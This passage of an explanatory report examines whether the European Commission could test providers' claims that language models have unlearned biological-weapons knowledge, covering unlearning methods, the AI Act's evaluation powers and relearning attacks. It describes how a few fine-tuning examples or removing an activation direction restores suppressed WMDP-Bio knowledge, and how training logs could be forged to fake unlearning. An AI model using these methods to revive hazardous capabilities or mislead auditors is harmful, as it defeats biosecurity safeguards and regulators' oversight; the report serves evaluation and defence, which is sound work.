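# Testing AI unlearning against fine-tuning under the EU AI Act's evaluation powers

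## Unlearning, fine-tuning and the EU's evaluation powers

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove specific knowledge from a trained AI model. *SoK* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025), a survey of the field, traces much of the interest in it to privacy and copyright law, above all to the right of individuals in the European Union to have their personal data deleted. Developers can also use unlearning for safety. If a model has learned facts that would help someone build a biological weapon, its developer can try to remove them and then tell customers and regulators that the knowledge is gone.

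Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has empowered the European Commission, the EU's executive, to conduct its own examinations of the most widely used and most capable models. Whether it could check a developer's claim of this kind depends partly on how models store knowledge and partly on how much access it has a right to.

### Weights and fine-tuning

A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, is essentially a very long calculation. The program turns the user's text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with a fixed set of other numbers, called weights or parameters, to get a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Large models have many billions of weights, and no single weight stands for a fact. What a model has learned about anthrax is spread over weights that it also uses for grammar,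 chemistry and cooking, so nobody can look up an entry on anthrax and delete it.

Training sets the model's weights. The training program has the model predict each next word in a passage of text, then computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gave the true next word a low probability. It then computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. As this is repeated over an enormous amount of text, the model learns to predict well, and in the process it learns a great deal about the subjects the text covers.

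Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a chosen, usually small, set of data. Developers use it to turn a model that only predicts text into an assistant that follows instructions, or to adapt a general model to contract law or customer service. It costs far less than the original training because it starts from the trained weights. For the same reason, fine-tuning can strengthen something the model has half learned with fewer examples than teaching it from scratch would take.

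### How a model can answer wrongly and still hold the knowledge

A model's wrong answer is weaker evidence than it seems that a fact is missing from its weights. Suppose a model was trained many times on the sentence "*Bordetella pertussis* causes whooping cough". It may well answer correctly when asked which disease *Bordetella pertussis* causes, but name some other bacterium when asked which one causes whooping cough. The link between the two is in the weights, but the training text rarely named the disease before the bacterium.

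*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) measured this gap in ordinary models. It distinguishes facts a model never encoded from facts it encoded but cannot recall when asked, two failures that look identical in a test score. To detect encoding, the researchers gave the model a context like the one in which it had probably met the fact during training, and let it complete the sentence. They tested 13 models and graded more than four million answers. The models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but were no worse at recognising the right answer to a reversed question in a list of options. They had encoded the fact, but whether they could recall it depended on how the question was worded.

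A second line of work examines a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Researchers can train a small separate program to judge from these activations which of several candidate answers is correct. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared such internal rankings with rankings based only on the model's output. Across three models, the internal method consistently found more knowledge, with an average relative gap of 40%. A model can also rank the correct answer first internally and still fail to produce it in many repeated attempts, according to the review of earlier research in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026).

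None of these models had gone through unlearning. Their recall failures were accidental, mostly involving rare facts or awkward phrasings, so the 40% figure does not estimate how much knowledge survives a deliberate attempt at deletion. But the experiments do show that a model can store a fact and still fail to give the correct answer, and that a tester who sees only answers may be unable to tell whether the fact is absent or inaccessible.

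### How developers unlearn

The cleanest way to remove knowledge from a model would be to train a new one from scratch on data that never contained it. This is rarely practical for the largest models. In early 2025 the European Commission, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that training a model at the AI Act's threshold for the most advanced systems costs tens of millions of euros. Unlearning is a cheaper substitute that aims to match the retrained model without building it. Ren and colleagues define the task as making the unlearned model's outputs as close as possible to those of a model trained without the unwanted data.

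In practice a developer assembles two collections of text. The forget set holds examples of what the model should lose, for instance papers on making a pathogen more transmissible. The retain set holds examples of what it should keep, which might include general biology as well as ordinary prose. The developer then fine-tunes the model on both at once, with a combined loss that Ren and colleagues write, in slightly different notation, as

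L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

where λ is a number the developer chooses to set how heavily the second term counts.

In the simplest method, gradient ascent, L_forget is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so each step lowers the probability of the text in the forget set instead of raising it. L_retain penalizes the loss of general ability. It can be the ordinary training loss on the retain set, or a measure of how far the model's predictions on that set have drifted from those of the original model.

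A reversed loss has no lower limit, since training can always reduce it further by pushing a probability closer to zero. If a developer lets training run too long, the model becomes bad at everything. Later methods try to limit this damage. One of them, negative preference optimisation, compares the model with its original version and gradually reduces the pressure once a forget-set answer has become much less likely than it was. Another group of methods trains the model to scramble its own activations whenever the unwanted subject comes up, rather than targeting the probabilities of particular answers. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and only add hidden instructions to the user's prompt.

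Ren and colleagues' definition of unlearning compares outputs with outputs, and both terms of the loss in gradient ascent depend only on the probabilities that the model assigns to text. Neither measures what remains in the weights once the answers have changed. Ren and colleagues report growing doubt about whether methods designed to remove knowledge do more than suppress it, leaving it stored but keeping it out of the answers. Most unlearning is also itself fine-tuning. If one short training run can push a subject out of a model's answers, another may be able to bring it back, and researchers have often done this.

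### What an API is

Most people who use a leading commercial model never have a copy of its weights. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and other people's software sends requests to the model and receives replies through an application programming interface (API).

The term "API" does not specify what kind of access an outsider gets. An API may return only finished answers, which gives the outsider query access, often called black-box access. It may also return the probabilities behind each word. A developer can also build an API that accepts a file of training examples, fine-tunes the model on the developer's own machines and lets the outsider query the altered version, all without releasing the weights. White-box access goes further and lets the tester read weights and activations, compute gradients and fine-tune the model at will.

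The type of access a tester has makes a large difference when checking a claim of unlearning. With only query access, a tester can vary the questions but not the model, and cannot tell from a refusal whether the developer changed the weights or just added an instruction to the prompt. A training interface lets the tester change the model and observe the effect. A legal right to access "through an API" might therefore be very useful or of little use, depending on whether the API allows training.

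### The AI Act and the AI Office

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) has a separate set of rules for general-purpose AI models. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines these as models of "significant generality" that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The large language models behind the well-known chatbots clearly meet it. The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market.

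Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, when those models significantly affect the EU market because of their reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act also uses training compute as a proxy. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

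In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents first among the large-scale harms that providers of these models must address. A provider could well cite unlearning as one of its measures against biological risk. Whether that claim is true would then affect both how dangerous the model is and whether the provider has complied with the law.

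The supervisor is the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The two are legally the same authority because the Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Providers' duties had by then applied for about a year, but the Commission could do little to enforce them. From 2 August 2026 it could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

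The power that matters for unlearning is in Article 92, which allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself. It may do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level or, if the documents and information it has already requested are insufficient, to assess whether a provider is complying with the Act. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. For either purpose, it may request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", according to paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 92*.

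The phrase names one channel and one object, source code, with an open category between them. Source code is the program that runs or trains a model, but it cannot produce answers without the weights. The sentence mentions neither weights nor fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds some detail and mentions weights, but still not fine-tuning. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page in the non-profit's online edition of the Act.

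The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to providers in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned safety, security and independent evaluation. Uuk (2026) recounts in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents, and several civil-society groups had published an open letter urging the European Council, which brings together the leaders of the member states, to ensure full enforcement of the Act. The groups called for evaluations as the next step after the Commission's requests for information, and complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest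 on what providers declare about themselves. A provider's statement that its model has unlearned dangerous biology would be one such declaration.

The EU is still discussing how deep an evaluation should go. In its *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, the European Commission invited proposals for a workshop, planned for January 2027, on evaluators who would work inside a company with access much like that of its employees. The Commission asked experts, among other things, what access these evaluators should have.

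### Three questions

Whether the Commission can check a claim of unlearning is really three questions:

1. What test would show that the knowledge has left the weights, and has not merely dropped out of the answers?
2. What access does that test need: queries, an API that runs training, or the weights themselves?
3. Can the Commission demand that access from a provider that would prefer to refuse it?

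The third question is a legal one, but the legal texts alone are not enough to answer it. The implementing regulation requires the access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so how much access the Commission may request depends on what a sound test needs.

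## What a claim that knowledge was removed asserts

Suppose a provider tells the AI Office that its new model no longer has any knowledge useful for biological weapons. That could mean any of four things:

1. The refusal claim: when someone asks the model an ordinary question about the subject, it declines or gives no useful answer.
2. The prompting claim: nobody can draw the knowledge out by changing what they feed to the model, however they word or disguise the request.
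3. The relearning claim: fine-tuning within a stated budget does not revive the knowledge.
4. The never-seen claim: the weights are as they would be if the model had never met the data.

Researchers have used "unlearning" loosely enough to cover all four. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) criticize earlier work for using it to mean both removing information and making it harder to reach, and they recommend that anyone proposing a method state which they intend. For a regulator worried about weapons, the relearning claim is the useful dividing line, because the developer has removed the knowledge if that claim is true and has at most suppressed it otherwise.

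### What would refute each claim

The refusal claim is the easiest to satisfy. It may be enough to give the model a hidden instruction to decline, or to fine-tune it to reply "I don't know" to questions about the subject. Ren and colleagues class the latter as suppression. One correct and useful answer to a plain question refutes the claim. If the developer claimed only that such answers are rare, a tester has to ask many questions and count how many get such an answer. Either way, the result concerns ordinary users, because direct questioning, in Deeb and Roger's comparison of tests, measures how often a model gives information away when nobody is trying to extract it.

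The prompting claim also covers people who are deliberately trying to extract the knowledge. A single successful prompt refutes it, but testers can't prove it because they can't try every prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour that testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce. Deeb and Roger give the example of RMU, an activation-scrambling method that held up well against many automated attacks before people broke it with prompts written by hand.

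To refute the relearning claim, a tester needs one training run within the budget that restores the knowledge, and some assurance that the run did not simply teach it anew. Without a budget, the claim is false of every capable model, because enough training in biology will teach biology. A useful budget limits the number of examples, the computing power, and the content of the training text, which can matter as much as the amount. Che and colleagues attacked unlearned models by fine-tuning them on biology papers in some runs and on ordinary encyclopedia text in others. A claim that covers only the encyclopedia text is much weaker than one that covers the papers.

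Deeb and Roger give a strict mathematical version of the never-seen claim. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The developer has fully removed the answer if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another. In other words, if the organization had been founded in 1949, the unlearned weights would not have been predictably different.

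Nobody can observe that alternative history, so researchers usually compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the data. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) says that privacy researchers may compare the two models' outputs, or the time each needs to relearn the data. Any trace of the data that is in the unlearned model but not the retrained one would refute the never-seen claim. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that comparing outputs is not enough, because a model can pass tests of its answers while recoverable traces remain in its internal representations. It proposes checking whether those representations have changed as they would have under retraining.

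The never-seen claim is the most demanding of the four, but it does not guarantee the others. A model that never saw any papers on a pathogen might still infer part of their contents from general microbiology, and answer when asked. Deeb and Roger limit their definition to unguessable facts for this reason. A regulator concerned with weapons should care about inferred answers as much as memorised ones.

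### Measuring how much came back

A relearning test produces three scores on the same set of questions: the original model's, the unlearned model's, and the unlearned model's after the attack. The recovered share combines them:

recovered share = (score after attack − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 0.70 on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of dual-use biology on which random guessing scores about 0.25. Unlearning lowers the model's score to 0.30. A tester then fine-tunes the unlearned model, which raises the score to 0.60. Fine-tuning restored 0.30 of the 0.40 that unlearning removed, so the recovered share is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

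Deeb and Roger report a different figure, the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's score after retraining divided by the original model's score after the same retraining. If the retraining left the original model in the example at 0.70, the recovery rate would be 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86. If the retraining had restored nothing, the recovery rate would still be 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43, while the recovered share would be 0. Their widely quoted finding of at least 88% is a recovery rate, so it does not mean that 88% of the lost score came back.

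The recovered share becomes unstable when unlearning has had little effect. Deeb and Roger estimate that the random choice of questions could shift their scores by up to about 0.055. In the invented example, an error of that size in the score after the attack would change the recovered share by about 0.14. If unlearning had only lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.60, the same error would change the share by 0.55.

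The recovered share can also mislead when the unlearned model does worse than guessing. Suppose unlearning lowers the score to 0.10 and an attack raises it to 0.25. The recovered share is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, even though the model still does no better than chance. The score of 0.10 is also suspicious, because a model is unlikely to avoid the right answers so consistently without some information about which ones they are. A tester should therefore publish the three scores along with the ratio.

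### Why the test needs a comparison model

In the invented example, the unlearned model's score rose from 0.30 to 0.60 after fine-tuning. The training may have either revived knowledge that was still in the weights or taught the model the subject from scratch. The recovered share is 0.75 in both cases.

To distinguish knowledge that survived unlearning from knowledge taught by the fine-tuning, the tester can fine-tune a similar model that never learned the material, using the same data and number of steps. Suppose this comparison model also starts at 0.30. If it finishes at 0.33, it learned very little from the training, and most of what the unlearned model gained must already have been there. If it finishes at 0.58, the training can account for nearly all of the gain, and the test provides almost no evidence about the unlearning. Relearning counts against the developer when it takes much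 less training than learning the material for the first time.

Many published tests lack such a baseline. Some count the training steps an unlearned model needs to regain its score. Deeb and Roger consider the missing baseline the main problem with this method, because a step count alone cannot show whether the knowledge was hidden or removed. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) adds that even training on the retain set may teach some of the forgotten knowledge to a model that never had it. This is plausible in biology, because the harmless microbiology in a retain set overlaps with hazardous microbiology.

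Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by choosing facts where learning some does not help a model answer questions about the others. They fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the facts and test it on the rest. If the facts are independent, the fine-tuning cannot have taught the model the facts in the test. They checked this with a list of made-up people and birth years. After training on four-fifths of the list, a model that had never learned it before answered at most 31.2% of the remaining questions correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

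Knowledge of dangerous biology does not divide into separate facts as neatly as birthdays do. Knowing how to grow one bacterium helps with growing another, and no list of facts captures the skill of working out why an experiment failed. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that suitable sets of facts are hard to build and that their method does not cover capabilities such as programming. A tester will therefore often still need a comparison model for weapons-related knowledge.

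The ideal comparison model is the same model retrained without the hazardous data, but retraining is usually too expensive. An older model, a smaller one or one from another developer is easier to find, but it may learn faster or slower for reasons unrelated to biology, so a small difference between it and the unlearned model proves little. If the unlearned model recovers after a few dozen examples and the substitute has barely improved after several thousand, the substitute is probably good enough.

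Some developers also train models to resist fine-tuning. Such a model could still hold the knowledge but relearn it as slowly as the comparison model at ordinary settings. Deeb and Roger overcame one defence of this kind by trying many learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and training lengths, so a fair budget must allow several attempts.

The comparison shows whether the developer removed the knowledge, but the danger also depends on the absolute cost of training, since an attacker can use the knowledge whether training revives it or teaches it anew. If a few hundred euros' worth of training on public papers would give any similar model the same ability, even genuine removal offers little protection. Conversely, relearning may cost a tenth as much as first learning and still be too expensive for most attackers.

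### Why the weights cannot prove what the model never saw

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a developer cannot prove the never-seen claim by handing over the weights, because the same weights can arise with or without a given piece of data.

Their argument starts from how training uses its examples. A training program usually handles them in batches, and each step changes the weights by

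w_new = w_old − η · (average gradient of the batch)

where η is the learning rate. The weights respond only to the average, so two different batches with the same average gradient produce exactly the same step. Now suppose a developer has to remove one document. It has a log of the whole training run, so it can find every batch that contained the document and look for a substitute batch, without the document, that gives almost the same step. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The developer ends up with a plausible log of a training run that never used the document and that leads to the weights it already had.

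They compare the model to a castle built from borrowed Lego bricks. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants theirs back, nothing in the castle shows whose brick was used.

Large batches make substitutes easier to find. If the gradients of single examples have variance σ², the average over b examples has variance σ²/b. The probability that this average lies at least ε from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bε²), which shrinks towards zero as b grows. Two batches whose averages are both within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other, so almost any very large batch can substitute for any other. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew batches at random and kept the one that came closest to the logged step. With large batches, the resulting weights differed from the logged weights by only about one part in a million in their measure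 of distance. They describe these results as initial and did not test a language model.

If "unlearned" means that the weights could have come from training without the document, a developer can meet the definition without changing the weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor cannot, in general, verify unlearning by examining the weights. They argue that the only claim an auditor can check is that the developer followed a particular procedure designed for outside scrutiny.

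Later work has questioned how practical forging is. An auditor can rerun the steps in a log and check that they lead to the recorded weights, allowing for tiny differences in results between computers. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured those differences and found that the errors in existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger, which makes them easy to detect. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, proved under certain mathematical assumptions that data points able to imitate a given gradient are extremely rare. A forger would have to use unusual data, which an auditor could look for with statistical tests.

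Both replies work only if the auditor has the training log or the batches. An auditor who has only the weights has nothing to rerun, so the objection to proof by weights still holds. Evidence for the never-seen claim has to come from the training process. *zkUnlearner* (2025), for example, proposes a cryptographic way to verify that a developer carried out an unlearning procedure, with defences against two published forging methods. Thudi and colleagues warn that verifying a computation would not be enough, because a developer could run a genuine computation on forged data. The auditor would also need some control over where the data came from.

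Their argument is strongest for single examples. The theorem about large batches assumes that the original and substitute data come from the same source, so it gives no reason to think that training on cookery and contract law could produce the weights of a model that knows virology. Single examples matter in privacy law, where a person may want to know whether a company used her medical record. But in biosecurity, removing one paper on a pathogen achieves little if ten others describe the same method, and a regulator mainly needs to know what someone could get the model to do.

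### Why the relearning claim stays testable

Forging a training history does not help a developer pass a relearning test. If two histories lead to the same weights, the same fine-tuning run will give the same result, apart from small numerical differences, so the tester does not need to know which history is true. The relearning claim is a prediction about what further training will do to the current model, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can check it.

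A successful attack refutes the claim, but a failed one supports it only for the methods the tester tried. Deeb and Roger say that passing their test does not guarantee that the knowledge was removed. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not bring back the others. A budget limits the length of each training run but leaves an enormous number of possible training texts, so a failed attack is meaningful evidence only if the tester searched those texts well enough.

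### Which claim the safety case needs

The relearning claim matters more for some models than for others, depending on who can change the weights. Four situations cover most cases.

In the most protected deployment, the model is closed, its weights are secure, and outsiders can only send it prompts. The safety argument then depends on the prompting claim. The refusal claim is not enough, because people seeking help with a weapon will not stop at the first refusal. Ren and colleagues suggest that keeping harmful knowledge out of the outputs may be sufficient for some uses, which is reasonable here. Outsiders cannot repeat a successful relearning test, but its result may still be useful, since Che and colleagues found that tampering attacks can help predict how a model will fare against untried prompts.

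Once the provider lets customers fine-tune the model through an API, outsiders can attempt the relearning that the provider claims will fail, even though the weights stay on its servers. The relevant budget depends on how much training data the service accepts, what it charges, and how often a customer can try again. If the provider also screens training files and refuses those about pathogens, its safety argument rests partly on the screening, and it should not attribute all of the protection to unlearning.

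If someone steals the weights, those controls no longer apply, and the thief can fine-tune without data limits or monitoring. A provider can answer that its security will prevent a theft, or that a theft would do little harm because the knowledge is gone. Only the second answer depends on the relearning claim, and the budget has to match the resources a capable thief could have. Recital 115 of the AI Act says that providers of models with systemic risk should consider accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft, among other risks, in their cybersecurity.

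The relearning claim matters most when the provider publishes the model for anyone to download. The provider cannot recall the copies, and attack methods will improve after the release. One skilled person can also restore the knowledge and share the altered model with people who could not have done so themselves, so the budget should reflect the strongest likely attacker rather than the average user. Developers have not always tested for this. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's reported safety testing before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering attacks.

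None of these safety arguments depends on the never-seen claim, but good evidence for it would help support the relearning claim, because a model never trained on the knowledge should take about as much training to learn it as any similar model.

A provider can also change how users access a model. It may let them only prompt the model at first, then open a fine-tuning service a year later. Evidence that was adequate for the prompt-only product would then leave the main risk untested, even though the weights had not changed.

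Recital 110 of the AI Act lists "release and distribution strategies, the potential to remove guardrails and other factors" among the influences on systemic risk. It also mentions ways a model could lower the barriers to developing biological weapons. The recital does not define guardrails or mention unlearning or fine-tuning, but suppressed knowledge fits the wording well because the suppression is a guardrail that a short training run can remove. This supports treating the relearning claim as relevant to systemic risk, especially when outsiders can fine-tune the model or obtain its weights. However, recitals only help to interpret the articles of an EU law and create no powers, so any right to run the test must come from Article 92 and its implementing rules.

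## How relearning tests work and what they have found

A relearning test consists of a short training run followed by an exam. The hard part is choosing the training text and settings. A tester who chooses poorly may miss knowledge that is still in the weights, or may teach the model the answers and mistake them for knowledge it already had.

### The steps of a test

The tester first chooses a training text. Researchers have used text from the forget set, related but harmless text such as general biology, and unrelated text such as encyclopedia articles or meaningless filler. Training on text from the forget set is the most direct attack, but it is also the most likely to teach the model something new. If harmless or unrelated text raises the score, the model is much less likely to have learned the answers from that text.

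The tester next chooses the amount of training, measured in steps or epochs. An epoch is one pass through the whole text, so training on ten examples, one at a time, for three epochs takes 30 steps. The tester also sets the learning rate. A rate that is too low hardly changes the model and one that is too high ruins it, so either can produce a low score for reasons unrelated to the unlearning. Careful testers therefore repeat the run at several learning rates and score the model at many points during training.

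The tester must also decide which weights to train. Full fine-tuning changes all of them, which takes a lot of memory. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small adapter beside them. Wherever the model multiplies by a table of weights W, it now uses, apart from a scaling factor,

W + B · A

where B has as many rows as W but only a few columns, and A has only a few rows but as many columns as W. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter adds about 131,000, less than 1% of that number. The product of B and A has the same shape as W, so the adapter can still affect every part of the table.

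The tester then gives the model an exam, which should consist of questions that the training text did not answer. If the questions are multiple-choice, the tester can take whichever letter from A to D the model gives the highest probability. This works even if the model would otherwise refuse or produce gibberish. A second exam tests general knowledge to check whether the unlearning or the attack has damaged the model's other abilities. Testers often use MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, for this.

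### Ten examples of harmless biology

Very little training can be enough to restore unlearned knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked three protected versions of Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. One version had gone through RMU, the activation-scrambling method, and another through negative preference optimisation (NPO). For comparison, they trained a third to refuse questions about hazardous biology. They fine-tuned each version with LoRA on 5 to 1,000 text examples and scored it on the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio.

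The table gives the percentage of questions that each version answered correctly, with recovered shares calculated from those scores.

| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| After unlearning or refusal training | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After 5 examples of forgotten material | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| After 10 examples of harmless biology | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
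| Recovered share after the 10 harmless examples | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Łucki and colleagues describe the ten harmless examples as unrelated. The examples came from the biology retain set, so they did not bear directly on the hazardous questions but were still about the same broad subject.

The ten examples cannot have taught the RMU model what it regained, because a rise from 29.9% to 61.6% amounts to about 400 more correct answers, far more than ten pieces of general biology could contain. The researchers also brought the knowledge back without any training or other change to the model's weights. At each layer of the model (one stage of its calculation), they worked out the average difference between the unlearned model's activations and the original model's on hazardous material. They then removed that direction from the activations as the unlearned model ran, which raised its score to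 64.7%, about where it had been before unlearning. When they estimated the direction without using the original model, the score still reached between 52% and 55%.

RMU therefore gave less protection against the ten examples than ordinary refusal training did. This is less surprising given that a survey by Ren and colleagues classes RMU as a method designed to suppress knowledge, and gradient ascent and NPO as methods designed to remove it. NPO held up best here, and Łucki and colleagues saw signs of deeper unlearning in it. But it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%. The comparison between columns is rough, because the researchers attacked the NPO and refusal versions with multiple-choice questions and the RMU version with plain text. With 1,000 harmless examples, all three versions regained everything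 they had lost.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger published their test a month later. They kept the test facts out of the fine-tuning data, so they could run a much larger attack without training the model on the answers.

The researchers used four sets of questions: the dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into categories that share little information, a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed, and a list of made-up birthdays. They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions. After making Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, unlearn all five parts, they fine-tuned it on four and tested it on the fifth. They then repeated the test with another part held out. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the fine-tuning and the test used multiple-choice questions, because unlearning that removes a fact should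 remove it in every format.

The researchers tried three unlearning methods: gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. For each attack, they ran six learning rates, scored the model after each of six epochs, and kept the best result. The recovery rate compares the unlearned model with the original after the same fine-tuning. It was at least 88% for every method on the three sets of facts the model had learned in its original training.

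Those results come from unlearning that lowered the score on other knowledge by no more than 5%. To test whether more damaging unlearning would better resist the attack, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the historical dates until the score on knowledge the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%. The attack still restored a high score on the unlearned dates.

The results were different for the birthdays, which were not in the model's original training data. The researchers first taught the model the list by fine-tuning, then made it unlearn it. RMU failed again, but gradient ascent and training on wrong answers brought the recovery rate below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a superficial way that is easier to reverse. They tested only one set of this kind, but the result is a reason for caution about demonstrations on planted facts. If a developer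 teaches a model invented facts and then removes them, that is only weak evidence that the same method would remove virology knowledge the model absorbed from thousands of documents during its original training.

### Why harmless text brings knowledge back

An earlier benchmark, BLUR, sorted training texts by how closely they matched the forgotten subject and found that closer texts revived more of the forgotten knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found two flaws in that comparison. The models trained for one epoch on texts of different sizes, so those given larger texts went through more steps. BLUR also scored each model only at the end, although recovery sometimes peaks partway through a run and then falls.

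Yoon and colleagues trained models on each text for the same number of steps, scored the model after every step and kept the highest score. Closely related text then lost most of its advantage. In models that had unlearned facts about Harry Potter, even training on "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use as filler, restored about as much knowledge as training on text about Harry Potter. They also cite a result from Deeb and Roger in which training on subjects such as chemistry restored forgotten answers about business.

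Their own explanation is the form of the sentences. They tested it with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, which a version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights had learned by fine-tuning. They made the model unlearn ten of the authors and then tried to revive those authors' full names with two different texts. One asked other things about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names, in the same form as the forgotten questions, but about different authors. To measure how alike two sentences are in form, they used

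similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sentence into the other) / (length of the longer sentence)

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten ones, while the questions about the same authors had 0.23.

The text with the same form revived the names far more reliably. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other authors' names brought the forgotten ones back after a few steps. Training on other facts about the ten authors brought back nothing, even after many steps and even though that text contained their full names. But the text gave the birthplace of a named author, while the exam required the name of an author born in a given place. Language models often fail to reverse a link of this kind even when nobody has tried to make them forget it.

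The gradients help explain the result. Yoon and colleagues found that questions with the same form as the forgotten ones push the weights in nearly the same direction, so a training step on the harmless text has almost the same effect as one on the forgotten text. Unlearning seems to have trained the model to avoid a certain kind of answer to a certain kind of question, and training on ordinary answers to similar questions reverses this. The researchers' remedy is to paraphrase the forget set into many forms before unlearning. This made the models more resistant to relearning from harmless text, and it made unlearning faster and less damaging.

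This experiment used the names of invented authors, which are very different from hazardous biology, and the warning about facts learned by fine-tuning applies here too. Still, the result gives testers a reason to include harmless questions written in the same form as the exam. It also means that a provider who screens customers' training files only for dangerous topics could let through text that undoes the unlearning.

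### Defences built to withstand relearning

Researchers have also designed unlearning methods specifically to survive fine-tuning. One approach, from 2025, borrows a general training technique called sharpness-aware minimisation. Ordinary unlearning looks for weights θ at which the loss L is low, but a small change to those weights may make the loss shoot up again. The sharpness-aware version looks for

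the θ that minimises the highest value of L(θ + δ), over all changes δ no larger than ρ

where ρ is a small number that the developer chooses. If every nearby set of weights also gives a low loss, an attacker should have to move the weights further to revive the knowledge.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, retested this approach and proposed another. They first examined which changes relearning reverses. A model's activations at one layer form a list of thousands of numbers that varies from one piece of text to the next. A standard statistical method can separate this variation into components. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. They found that unlearning mainly shifts activations along the dominant components. A relearning attack often reversed more than 90% of that shift,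 but much less of the shift along the minor components.

Under simplifying assumptions, they derive the fraction of the shift that an attack reverses along component k as roughly

1 − e^(−c · σ_k² · T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that component, T is the number of training steps in the attack and c is a constant. By this formula, a component with one hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to restore. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore strips the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that more of the change falls on the minor ones.

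They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with the held-out-facts design, training for 100 epochs on four-fifths of the facts. In the table, MLP Breaking is a method that pushes some of the model's activations away from their original values, and CIR is an earlier technique that filters out the most widely shared directions from each weight update. Scores are the average probability, in percent, that the model gave to the right answer, and the recovered shares are again calculated from these scores. The original model scored 64.0 on WMDP-Bio.

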